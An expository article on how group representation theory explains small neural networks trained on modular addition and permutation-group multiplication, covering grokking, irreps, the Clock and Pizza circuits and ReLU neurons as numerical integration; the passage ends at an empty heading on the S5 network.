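# Group representation theory as an explanation of neural networks trained on group operations

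## The task, the networks and the group theory needed

Group representation theory studies groups by writing their elements as matrices. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a neural network's weights how it computes its outputs, have used the theory to explain small networks trained on the *group composition task*, in which the network is given two elements a and b of a finite group and predicts their product ab. The simplest case is modular addition, where the network adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by n, and multiplying permutations is harder. In both cases the trained weights match objects from the theory, but researchers disagree about what those weights compute.

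### Two multiplication tables

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. The whole operation fits in a table of 25 entries.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The six ways of rearranging three objects form the group S3. The rearrangement e leaves every object where it is. The rearrangement r moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3 and the one in place 3 to place 1, and r² is r done twice. The other three are the swaps s₁, s₂ and s₃, where sᵢ leaves the object in place i where it is and exchanges the other two. The product ab means "first b, then a". In the table, a labels the row and b the column.

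| ab | e | r | r² | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | e | r | r² | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| **r** | r | r² | e | s₃ | s₁ | s₂ |
| **r²** | r² | e | r | s₂ | s₃ | s₁ |
| **s₁** | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | e | r | r² |
| **s₂** | s₂ | s₃ | s₁ | r² | e | r |
| **s₃** | s₃ | s₁ | s₂ | r | r² | e |

Order matters here, as it does not in addition: s₁s₂ is r, but s₂s₁ is r².

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of training networks on such tables in *Grokking*. They blanked out a random part of a table, trained a small transformer on the rest and tested it on the blanks, which they compared to solving a Sudoku. Their operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97 and the product of permutations of five objects (the group S5, with 120 elements). Each element entered the network as an abstract symbol, so the input didn't show that 4 comes after 3 or that a given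 symbol stood for a swap.

Power and colleagues pointed out that, as a consequence, two tables that differ only in the names of their elements define the same task. Multiplying 1, 2, 3 and 4 modulo 5 is the same task as addition modulo 4, because 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ modulo 5, and multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. Relabelling a group's elements can also give back the same table. For example, doubling every number modulo 5 sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, and every correct sum stays correct. Such a relabelling is an *automorphism*.

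### The network

Most work on groups beyond modular addition uses an architecture from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). For a group with n elements, the inputs a and b are each a one-hot vector, a list of n numbers with a 1 in the element's position and 0 everywhere else. A left embedding matrix turns a into 256 numbers, and a right embedding matrix does the same for b. A hidden layer of 128 neurons takes weighted sums of these 512 numbers and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. An unembedding matrix then turns the 128 results into n *logits*, one score per candidate answer, and the network predicts the element with the highest logit.

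No nonlinearity stands between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so one can multiply the two sets of weights together and treat them as one. Each neuron's *pre-activation*, its input before the ReLU, is then a number looked up from a plus a number looked up from b:

```
logit(c) = sum over neurons i of  u_i(c) · ReLU( f_i(a) + g_i(b) )
```

Here f_i, g_i and u_i are lists with one entry per group element. S3 has six elements, so a neuron in a network trained on it would amount to eighteen numbers. Because each list is a function on the group, mathematical tools for such functions apply to the weights.

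The network needs the ReLU. Without it, every logit would be a function of a and c plus a function of b and c. Averaged over all input pairs, the correct answer's logit would then equal the average wrong answer's, so no choice of weights could give the correct answer the highest logit for every pair.

Chughtai and colleagues trained on a random 40% of the table and tested on the rest. For S5, they used 5,760 of the 14,400 pairs for training and 8,640 for testing. They ran 250,000 steps of gradient descent, each on the full training set, with *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero. They also trained a one-layer transformer that takes a, b and an equals sign as input. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the simpler set-up so that the two papers' findings would be comparable, but reached a different account of how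 the network works.

### Grokking

The early experiments drew attention for *grokking* more than for their use of groups. Power and colleagues gave this name to generalising to held-out examples long after fitting the training examples. When they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near a million.

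The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For S5, with a training share of around 25 to 30%, removing one further percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose roughly together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions tested. On some operations, networks never generalised within the allotted steps. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, they only memorised the training data, even with 95% of the table.

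Later work showed that grokking does not depend on these tables. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. They trace it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks. Group theory is therefore used here to explain what a network computes once it generalises, and should not be expected to explain why generalisation comes late. Networks that have grokked are convenient to study for this purpose because they answer every held-out pair correctly and, as Stander and colleagues note, have often formed cleaner circuits.

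### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A *group* is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, meaning (ab)c = a(bc). The set must contain an identity e that changes nothing, and every element g must have an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it. In S3 each swap is its own inverse, and r and r² are inverses of each other. Addition modulo n gives the *cyclic group* of n elements, with 0 as the identity.

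A *subgroup* is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation. S3 has one subgroup of three elements, {e, r, r²}, and three subgroups of two elements. One of the two-element subgroups is H = {e, s₃}, the rearrangements that leave place 3 alone. Multiplying every element of H by a fixed element g gives the *left coset* gH if g is on the left, and the *right coset* Hg if g is on the right.

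| | Cosets of H = {e, s₃} | What the members of each coset share |
|---|---|---|
| Left | {e, s₃}, {r, s₂}, {r², s₁} | where they send the object in place 3 |
| Right | {e, s₃}, {r, s₁}, {r², s₂} | which object they bring to place 3 |

Both the left cosets and the right cosets divide the group into non-overlapping pieces of equal size. For the subgroup {e, r, r²}, the left and right cosets are the same, namely the subgroup itself and the set of three swaps. Mathematicians call such a subgroup *normal*. When a subgroup is normal, the cosets containing a and b determine the coset containing ab, just as the parities of two integers determine the parity of their sum. H lacks this property, because r and s₂ are in the same left coset of H, but r·r = r² and s₂·r = s₃ are in different ones.

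A subgroup H that is not normal has at least one conjugate different from itself, where the *conjugate* of H by g is the subgroup gHg⁻¹. Conjugating H = {e, s₃} by r gives {e, s₁}, the rearrangements that leave place 1 alone, because r carries the object in place 3 to place 1. Any two conjugate subgroups share a coset, which is a left coset of one and a right coset of the other. For example, {r, s₂} is a left coset of {e, s₃} and a right coset of {e, s₁}, and it contains exactly the rearrangements that send the object in place 3 to place 1. The coset account, the claim of Stander and colleagues that neurons detect which coset the product lies in, relies on these shared cosets.

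### Representations and characters

A *representation* ρ assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For example, one representation of S3 uses the 3×3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the entries of a vector. Shuffling doesn't change a vector with three equal entries, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional piece, acting on those vectors, and a two-dimensional piece, acting on vectors whose entries sum to zero. A representation that cannot be split into smaller ones is an *irreducible representation*, or irrep.

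S3 has three irreps. The trivial one sends every element to the number 1. The sign irrep sends e, r and r² to 1 and the swaps to −1. The two-dimensional irrep treats the group as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. With corners 1, 2 and 3 at angles of 120°, 240° and 0°, as in the lecture notes *Introduction to representation theory* (2009), r becomes a rotation by 120° and s₃ a reflection in the horizontal axis:

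```
ρ(r)  = ( −1/2   −√3/2 )        ρ(s₃) = ( 1    0 )
        (  √3/2  −1/2  )                ( 0   −1 )
```

The other matrices follow by multiplication.

A representation is *faithful* if it sends only the identity to the identity matrix. The two-dimensional irrep is faithful, but the sign irrep is not, because it sends r and e to the same matrix. A set of representations is also called faithful if the identity is the only element that all of them send to the identity matrix.

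The *character* χ of a representation maps each group element to the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. Groupprops' *Standard representation of symmetric group:S3* gives the character of the two-dimensional irrep as the number of objects the permutation fixes, minus 1. The number of fixed objects is the trace of the permutation matrix, and subtracting 1 removes the trivial representation's contribution.

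| Irrep of S3 | e | r, r² | s₁, s₂, s₃ | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | −1 | 0 | yes |

Almost everything that researchers have said about these networks rests on two facts about irreps. One concerns their matrix entries. Each entry of an irrep's matrix is itself a function on the group, a list of n numbers, so an irrep of dimension d supplies d² of them. The functions from all the irreps together are orthogonal to one another (multiply any two entry by entry, add up, and the result is 0), and they fill the whole space of functions on the group. The squares of the dimensions therefore add up to n. For S3 that is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the six functions are these:

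| | e | r | r² | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ρ, top left | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| ρ, top right | 0 | −√3/2 | √3/2 | −√3/2 | √3/2 | 0 |
| ρ, bottom left | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 | −√3/2 | √3/2 | 0 |
| ρ, bottom right | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

The other fact is that a character is largest at the identity. Chughtai and colleagues give a short proof. In a group of n elements, combining n copies of any element g gives the identity, so ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix. The d eigenvalues of ρ(g) are therefore complex numbers of length 1, and the character is their sum. The sum equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, which means ρ(g) is the identity matrix. In a faithful representation, only the identity element maps to that matrix, so the character reaches its maximum only there.

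### The Fourier transform on a group

Since the matrix entries fill the space, any function f on a group breaks up into one part per irrep. The *group Fourier transform* measures the parts, and an inverse formula puts f back together:

```
F(ρ) = sum over g of  f(g) ρ(g)

f(g) = (1/n) · sum over irreps ρ of  d_ρ · trace( F(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹) )
```

The function f that is 1 on the subgroup {e, s₃} and 0 elsewhere has transform 2 at the trivial irrep and 0 at the sign irrep. At the two-dimensional irrep, its transform is ρ(e) + ρ(s₃), a matrix with 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The inverse formula then gives f = 1/3 + 2/3 · (top left entry of ρ), which can be checked against the table above. This function records only membership in the subgroup, yet it is a constant plus a piece of a single irrep. Weights concentrated on one irrep therefore do not show by themselves whether a network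 stores that irrep's matrices or sorts elements into cosets.

For the cyclic group this is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. The irreps over the complex numbers are one-dimensional, and the one with label k sends x to e^(2πikx/n). Network weights are real numbers, though, and over the reals the labels k and n − k merge into a single 2×2 rotation matrix:

```
ρ_k(x) = ( cos(2πkx/n)   −sin(2πkx/n) )
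         ( sin(2πkx/n)    cos(2πkx/n) )
```

The label k is the *frequency*, and k and −k count as the same frequency. Besides the trivial irrep, addition modulo 5 has two frequencies, and addition modulo 113, which Chughtai and colleagues also studied, has 56. If n is even, there is also a one-dimensional irrep that sends even numbers to 1 and odd numbers to −1. A frequency is faithful when k and n have no common factor greater than 1. Modulo 6, frequency 2 makes a full turn at x = 3, so it maps 3 and 0 to the same rotation. For a prime modulus, every frequency is faithful.

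The rule about d² functions holds for irreps over the complex numbers. A real rotation matrix has four entries but only two distinct functions, a cosine and a sine, each appearing twice up to sign. For n = 5 the count is therefore 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. For S3 the rule also holds with real matrices, because all its complex irreps can be written using them.

### Scoring the candidates for one product

Suppose a network gave each candidate c the score χ(abc⁻¹), where χ is the character of a faithful irrep. The right answer would get the highest score, because abc⁻¹ would then be the identity, the only element where χ reaches its maximum.

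If a = s₁ and b = s₂ in S3, their product is r, and multiplying the matrices ρ(s₁) and ρ(s₂) gives the 120° rotation ρ(r). The six scores are as follows.

| Candidate c | e | r | r² | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc⁻¹ | r | e | r² | s₃ | s₁ | s₂ |
| Two-dimensional character | −1 | **2** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign character | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of both | 0 | **3** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

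The right answer scores 2, and the next-highest answers score 0. The sign character alone would leave a three-way tie, because the sign irrep is not faithful. Every character peaks at the right answer, so their sum does too, and adding the sign character here increases the lead from 2 to 3.

In modular addition the same recipe gives the score 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the right answer 2 scores 2, its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.62, and 0 and 4 score about −1.62. Adding the scores for k = 2 raises the right answer to 4 and brings all the others to −1. Combining frequencies matters much more for a large modulus, because with n = 113 and k = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by only about 0.003.

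The formula specifies the scores but not how a network computes them. In Chughtai and colleagues' matrix-multiplication account, the network stores the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them and computes characters from the product. But Stander and colleagues show that counting the cosets that contain both ab and c can produce scores that correlate with the same characters.

### Universality and the open questions

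Interpretability researchers call a property of the input that a network represents a *feature*, and a set of linked features with the weights between them a *circuit*. Chughtai and colleagues chose the group composition task to test whether different networks learn the same ones. *Strong universality* is the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits. *Weak universality* is the claim that they draw on one family of features and circuits, but which members they learn varies from run to run. On this task, the family could be all the irreps of the group, and networks could differ in which ones they use. A careful study of one small network carries over to others if strong universality holds, whereas under weak universality researchers have to study many networks even to learn which features and circuits are possible.

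How does a trained network use a and b to compute a score that is highest at ab, and what kinds of evidence can distinguish between the competing explanations? Why do networks learn different frequencies in different training runs? Which claims of universality hold across many trained networks? Does the group theory explain anything about these networks that a plain description of the circuit would not?

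## Reading the weights: modular addition

Researchers have studied modular addition more closely than any other group composition task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out most of its computation from the weights. In their account, the network places each number on a few circles, adds by rotating around them, and gives the highest logit to the candidate answer whose angle on each circle matches the sum's. Other researchers then built such networks by hand, found a variant that works without multiplication, and explained what the ReLU neurons contribute.

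### The circuit for addition modulo 113

The network's three inputs are a, b and an equals sign, and it turns each into an *embedding*, a vector of 128 numbers. Four *attention heads* then carry information from a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average over the positions, with weights that depend on a and b. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result, and a linear map turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay.

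With w short for 2πk/113, the proposed computation at frequency k has three steps:

```
1. embedding      cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)

2. middle layers  cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
                  sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. logits         cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
                  added up over the frequencies k
```

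Step 2 amounts to multiplying the rotation matrices ρ_k(a) and ρ_k(b). The cosine in step 3 is half the character of frequency k at a + b − c.

The evidence for step 1 is a Fourier transform of the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have a non-negligible size, and the later layers make significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Step 2 needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Attention can supply them because each head multiplies its attention weights by vectors, and both depend on the inputs. In each head, the weight on a is close to a constant plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, at a single frequency. This formula explains 98 to 99% of the variance in the attention weights. Two of the heads produce products this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two follow frequency 42 with opposite signs, so their variation cancels, and Nanda and colleagues suggest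 that they only enlarge the embeddings. By elimination, the products at the remaining frequencies must come from the ReLU neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance.

For step 3, the map from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the map's size. Along each of the ten directions, a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in the neurons' output. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

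A good fit could still miss something the network needs, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the network (*ablation*) and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
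| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. In three of the ablations, the network performed better with only the proposed mechanism left, so most of what the fits fail to explain seems to be noise. These results are strong evidence about which functions the logits depend on, but much weaker evidence about how a layer of ReLU neurons produces them.

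Four more training runs with new random seeds produced the same kind of circuit but with different frequencies: {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. Fits were weaker in some other set-ups. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, Nanda and colleagues found only two key frequencies, whose cosines explained 63.9% of the variance in the logits.

### Why one frequency is not enough

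A single frequency ranks the right answer first, but only by a small margin. At frequency k, a candidate that is off by d scores 1 − cos(2πkd/113) lower than the right answer. For k = 14 and d = 8, kd is 112, one short of a full turn of 113, so the gap is only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Every frequency has such a near-tie because 113 is prime, which means some d always brings kd within one of a multiple of 113.

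The wrong answers that nearly tie with the correct one differ from frequency to frequency. The table shows the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer as the main network's five frequencies are added one at a time, with equal weights.

| Frequencies | Closest wrong answers | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | a + b ± 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | a + b ± 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | a + b ± 55 | 0.67 |
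| 14, 35, 41, 42 | a + b ± 16 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | a + b ± 16 | 2.41 |

Frequency 42 adds little to the lead because its cosine at a distance of 16 is still 0.94. Frequency 52 has a cosine of −0.65 at that distance and more than triples the lead.

The size of the lead matters because the loss depends on differences between logits. If the two closest wrong answers trail by 16 logits, they contribute a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly what the network reached. Getting this lead from frequency 14 alone would require multiplying the cosine by about 10,000, whereas a factor of about 7 is enough with all five frequencies. Weight decay penalizes several moderate waves much less than one enormous wave.

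### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that one can write down weights for modular addition without any training. The network has one hidden layer, no attention and no biases, and each neuron squares its pre-activation. A neuron of frequency k has these weights, with w = 2πk/n for a modulus n:

```
from input a:      cos(wa + φ₁)
from input b:      cos(wb + φ₂)
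to candidate c:    cos(wc + φ₃)        where φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃
```

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random and differ from neuron to neuron. Squaring the pre-activation produces the product that addition needs. With A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂,

```
(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)
```

Multiplying the last term by the output weight gives ½cos(w(a+b−c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃) plus a second wave. The rule for the phases reduces the first wave to ½cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the same in every neuron of that frequency, so these waves add up. Every other term keeps a random phase, so those terms roughly cancel over many neurons. Gromov's network uses all the frequencies, and the sum of their waves is high at c = a + b and equally low everywhere else, as with both frequencies modulo 5.

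The construction also predicts that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ should be near 0 in each neuron of a trained network. Gromov trained networks on addition modulo 97 and found the values clustered tightly around 0, more so with the AdamW optimiser than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the hand-written network, presumably because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random phases. The same weights work with ReLU in place of squaring if the network is wider, although Gromov did not prove this.

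Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that Gromov had shown only that the trained weights are roughly single-frequency, which does not establish that the networks follow the formula. This objection somewhat understates the evidence from the phase measurement, but Gromov did not test the formula by intervening on trained networks. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the construction to longer sums and reported qualitatively similar weights in a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11.

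### The Clock and the Pizza

The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, partly through attention. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the role of attention by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which only adds the vectors for a and b. Both kinds learned circular embeddings and answered every held-out pair correctly, but their logits had different patterns.

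Zhong and colleagues named the circuit of Nanda and colleagues the *Clock*, because it adds two angles as one does when working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The constant-attention networks followed what they called the *Pizza* algorithm. It starts from the midpoint of the two embedded points E_a = (cos wa, sin wa) and E_b = (cos wb, sin wb):

```
(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )
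```

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. To find the sum, the network has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The angle of the line is only half the angle of the sum, and a midpoint can lie on either side of the centre. Absolute values deal with both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t and does not change when t moves by half a turn. ReLU neurons can easily compute an absolute value, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logits at one frequency are then:

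```
Clock:   cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza:   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

The additional factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so the Pizza cannot distinguish these pairs. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the correct answer still has only a small lead when they are nearly opposite. This is another reason to use several frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others.

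Zhong and colleagues based two tests on the differences between the formulas. *Gradient symmetricity* is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over many inputs. A network that begins by adding the embeddings should score close to 1. *Distance irrelevance* is calculated from the logits of correct answers. It is their standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. A Pizza network should score low because the additional factor in its formula depends on a − b.

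| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

With its embeddings cut down to a single circle, the constant-attention network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly. It failed at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained over 99% of the variance in the remaining logits for each of the network's three main circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

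A high explained variance for one formula means little unless it is compared with the figure for the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that trigonometric functions of the Clock type explain 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the Pizza formula, and that the reverse fit gives the same figure. A high distance irrelevance also does not prove that a network multiplies embeddings through attention. Zhong and colleagues found that a network without attention that concatenated the two embeddings generally scored very high. Concatenation lets each neuron treat a and b differently, as in the architecture that Chughtai and colleagues used for other groups.

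To study the role of attention, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with circular embeddings tended towards the Pizza when attention was mostly constant and towards the Clock when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to favour the Clock. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Ordinary attention does not guarantee a Clock, since after several tries they obtained a Pizza from a network of width 1,024 that used it. In another run, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and faded as the network became a Clock.

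Most of the networks fit neither description. Only 34.3% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy passed the strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

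Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had established what the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs are, finding the outputs by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues set out to explain how the layer computes those outputs. They analysed a transformer with constant attention, trained on addition modulo 59, whose key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Each neuron in it has one main frequency, which is almost always the same in its input and output weights. It also has an input phase φ and an output phase ψ. When Yip and colleagues plotted one against the other, they found that ψ is almost exactly 2φ, and that the input phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Apart from its overall strength, a neuron with phase φ therefore contributes this to the logit of c:

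```
ReLU( cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) ) · cos(wc + 2φ)
```

The size of the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for all neurons of that frequency, so it can be moved outside the sum. What remains is a sum over many evenly spread phases, which approximates an integral:

```
∫ from −π to π of  ReLU( cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) ) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the ReLU lets through the other half of the wave, but the integral has the same value, which is why the Pizza formula contains an absolute value.

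The integral doubles the angle because clipping a cosine at zero adds a wave at twice the frequency. The Fourier series of ReLU(cos θ) begins 1/π + ½cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ. The output weight varies as 2φ, so only the cos 2θ term contributes to the integral. Squaring a cosine also produces a cos 2θ term, which helps explain why Gromov's weights work with either kind of neuron. The phase rules also agree, since Gromov's condition φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ becomes ψ = 2φ when a and b enter with the same phase φ.

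In the main network, the sum over neurons differs from the integral by 3 to 5% of the integral's typical size. Yip and colleagues also derived an upper bound on this error from the weights and phases alone, without running the layer on all inputs. The bound is 48 to 70%, which is informative but far above the actual error. They then trained 150 more networks with other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron not dominated by a constant term had matching input and output frequencies. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of these frequencies. The explanation fits most of the networks, but not all.

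Across all the logits of the main network, the Clock formula fitted better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, although the network had no attention with which to multiply. This at first seemed to contradict the Pizza account, but Yip and colleagues traced it to a smaller wave in most neurons at twice the main frequency. On its own, this wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. For nearly opposite pairs, the Pizza formula gives the right answer almost no lead over the others, but cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the new term raises the right answer's logit.

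The Fourier series of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| begins 2/π + (4/(3π))cos(w(a−b)). Subtracting some of the second term makes the factor more nearly constant, and a constant factor gives the Clock's logits. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed circles at double the frequency in their Pizza networks, but concluded that they mattered little in the end, because removing them from the trained network lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Both findings can hold, since the additional wave may change the logits considerably but few of the answers.

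### What these descriptions leave unexplained

Later work has kept the main elements of this picture from 2023 and 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm recovered from networks that grok modular addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) revisits the Clock and the Pizza using the definitions and tests of Zhong and colleagues. It is less settled whether the two are distinct algorithms. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) credits work from 2025 with unifying all the known addition algorithms in one framework.

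Group theory suggests why the weights should be sinusoids, which none of the circuit descriptions explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the functions e^(2πikx/n) turn a shift of the input into multiplication by a fixed number, so addition becomes simple in those coordinates. The book adds that a network need not implement the formula literally. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) compared hand-built networks for addition modulo 97 over 40 random seeds. With squaring neurons, cosine input weights gave the highest accuracy, as in Gromov's construction. With ReLU neurons, square waves did better at every width tested. The exact shape of the wave thus seems to depend partly on the nonlinearity.

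The circuit also does not explain why the network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in particular. The near-ties explain why it needs several frequencies, but the other four seeds did equally well with different ones. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant modulo 113 is an automorphism that can turn any frequency into any other, so the addition table gives no frequency an advantage. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to the random initial weights.

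For a different group, the recipe of cosines and sines has to change, but sometimes relabelling the elements is enough. Gromov could train a network on modular multiplication but found no formula for its weights, and later researchers reported that transformers trained on the task use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. According to Nguyen, the ordering of the numbers hid the pattern. As with the powers of 2 modulo 5, multiplication modulo any prime becomes addition of exponents once each non-zero number is written as a power of one suitable number. Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent and found that the trained transformer was running a Clock. No relabelling can turn multiplication in S3 or S5 into addition, because the order of the factors matters in those groups but not in addition. Their irreps include matrices that do not commute, so adding angles on circles cannot represent every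 product.

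## Reading the weights: permutation groups, irreducible representations and cosets

For groups in which the order of the factors matters, matrices can take the place of angles. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that small networks trained on such groups multiply irrep matrices. A year later, Stander and colleagues trained the same architecture and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign irrep. In their account, the neurons detect which cosets the product lies in. Both teams worked mainly on S5, the group of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and much of what they observed in the weights is the same.

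### Multiplying matrices

The matrix-multiplication account has three steps for each irrep ρ that a network uses:

```
1. embedding       a → ρ(a)      b → ρ(b)
2. hidden layer    ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)
3. logits          trace( ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) ) = χ(abc⁻¹)
```

Step 3 needs no nonlinearity. The trace of a product of two d×d matrices is a sum of d² products of entries, and the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) are fixed for each candidate c, so the unembedding can store them as weights. Only step 2 must multiply two input-dependent quantities. A network can run this circuit for several irreps in parallel and add the scores.

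For the cyclic group, the account reduces to the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found for addition modulo 113, because the irreps are rotation matrices and multiplying them adds their angles. The hidden neurons also match. Nanda and colleagues fitted them with nine-term polynomials, and Chughtai and colleagues point out that two of the terms are redundant. The remaining seven are a constant and two terms each for ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab). *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still describes the circuit in these three steps, then extends it to operations that do not form a group.

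### The S5 network

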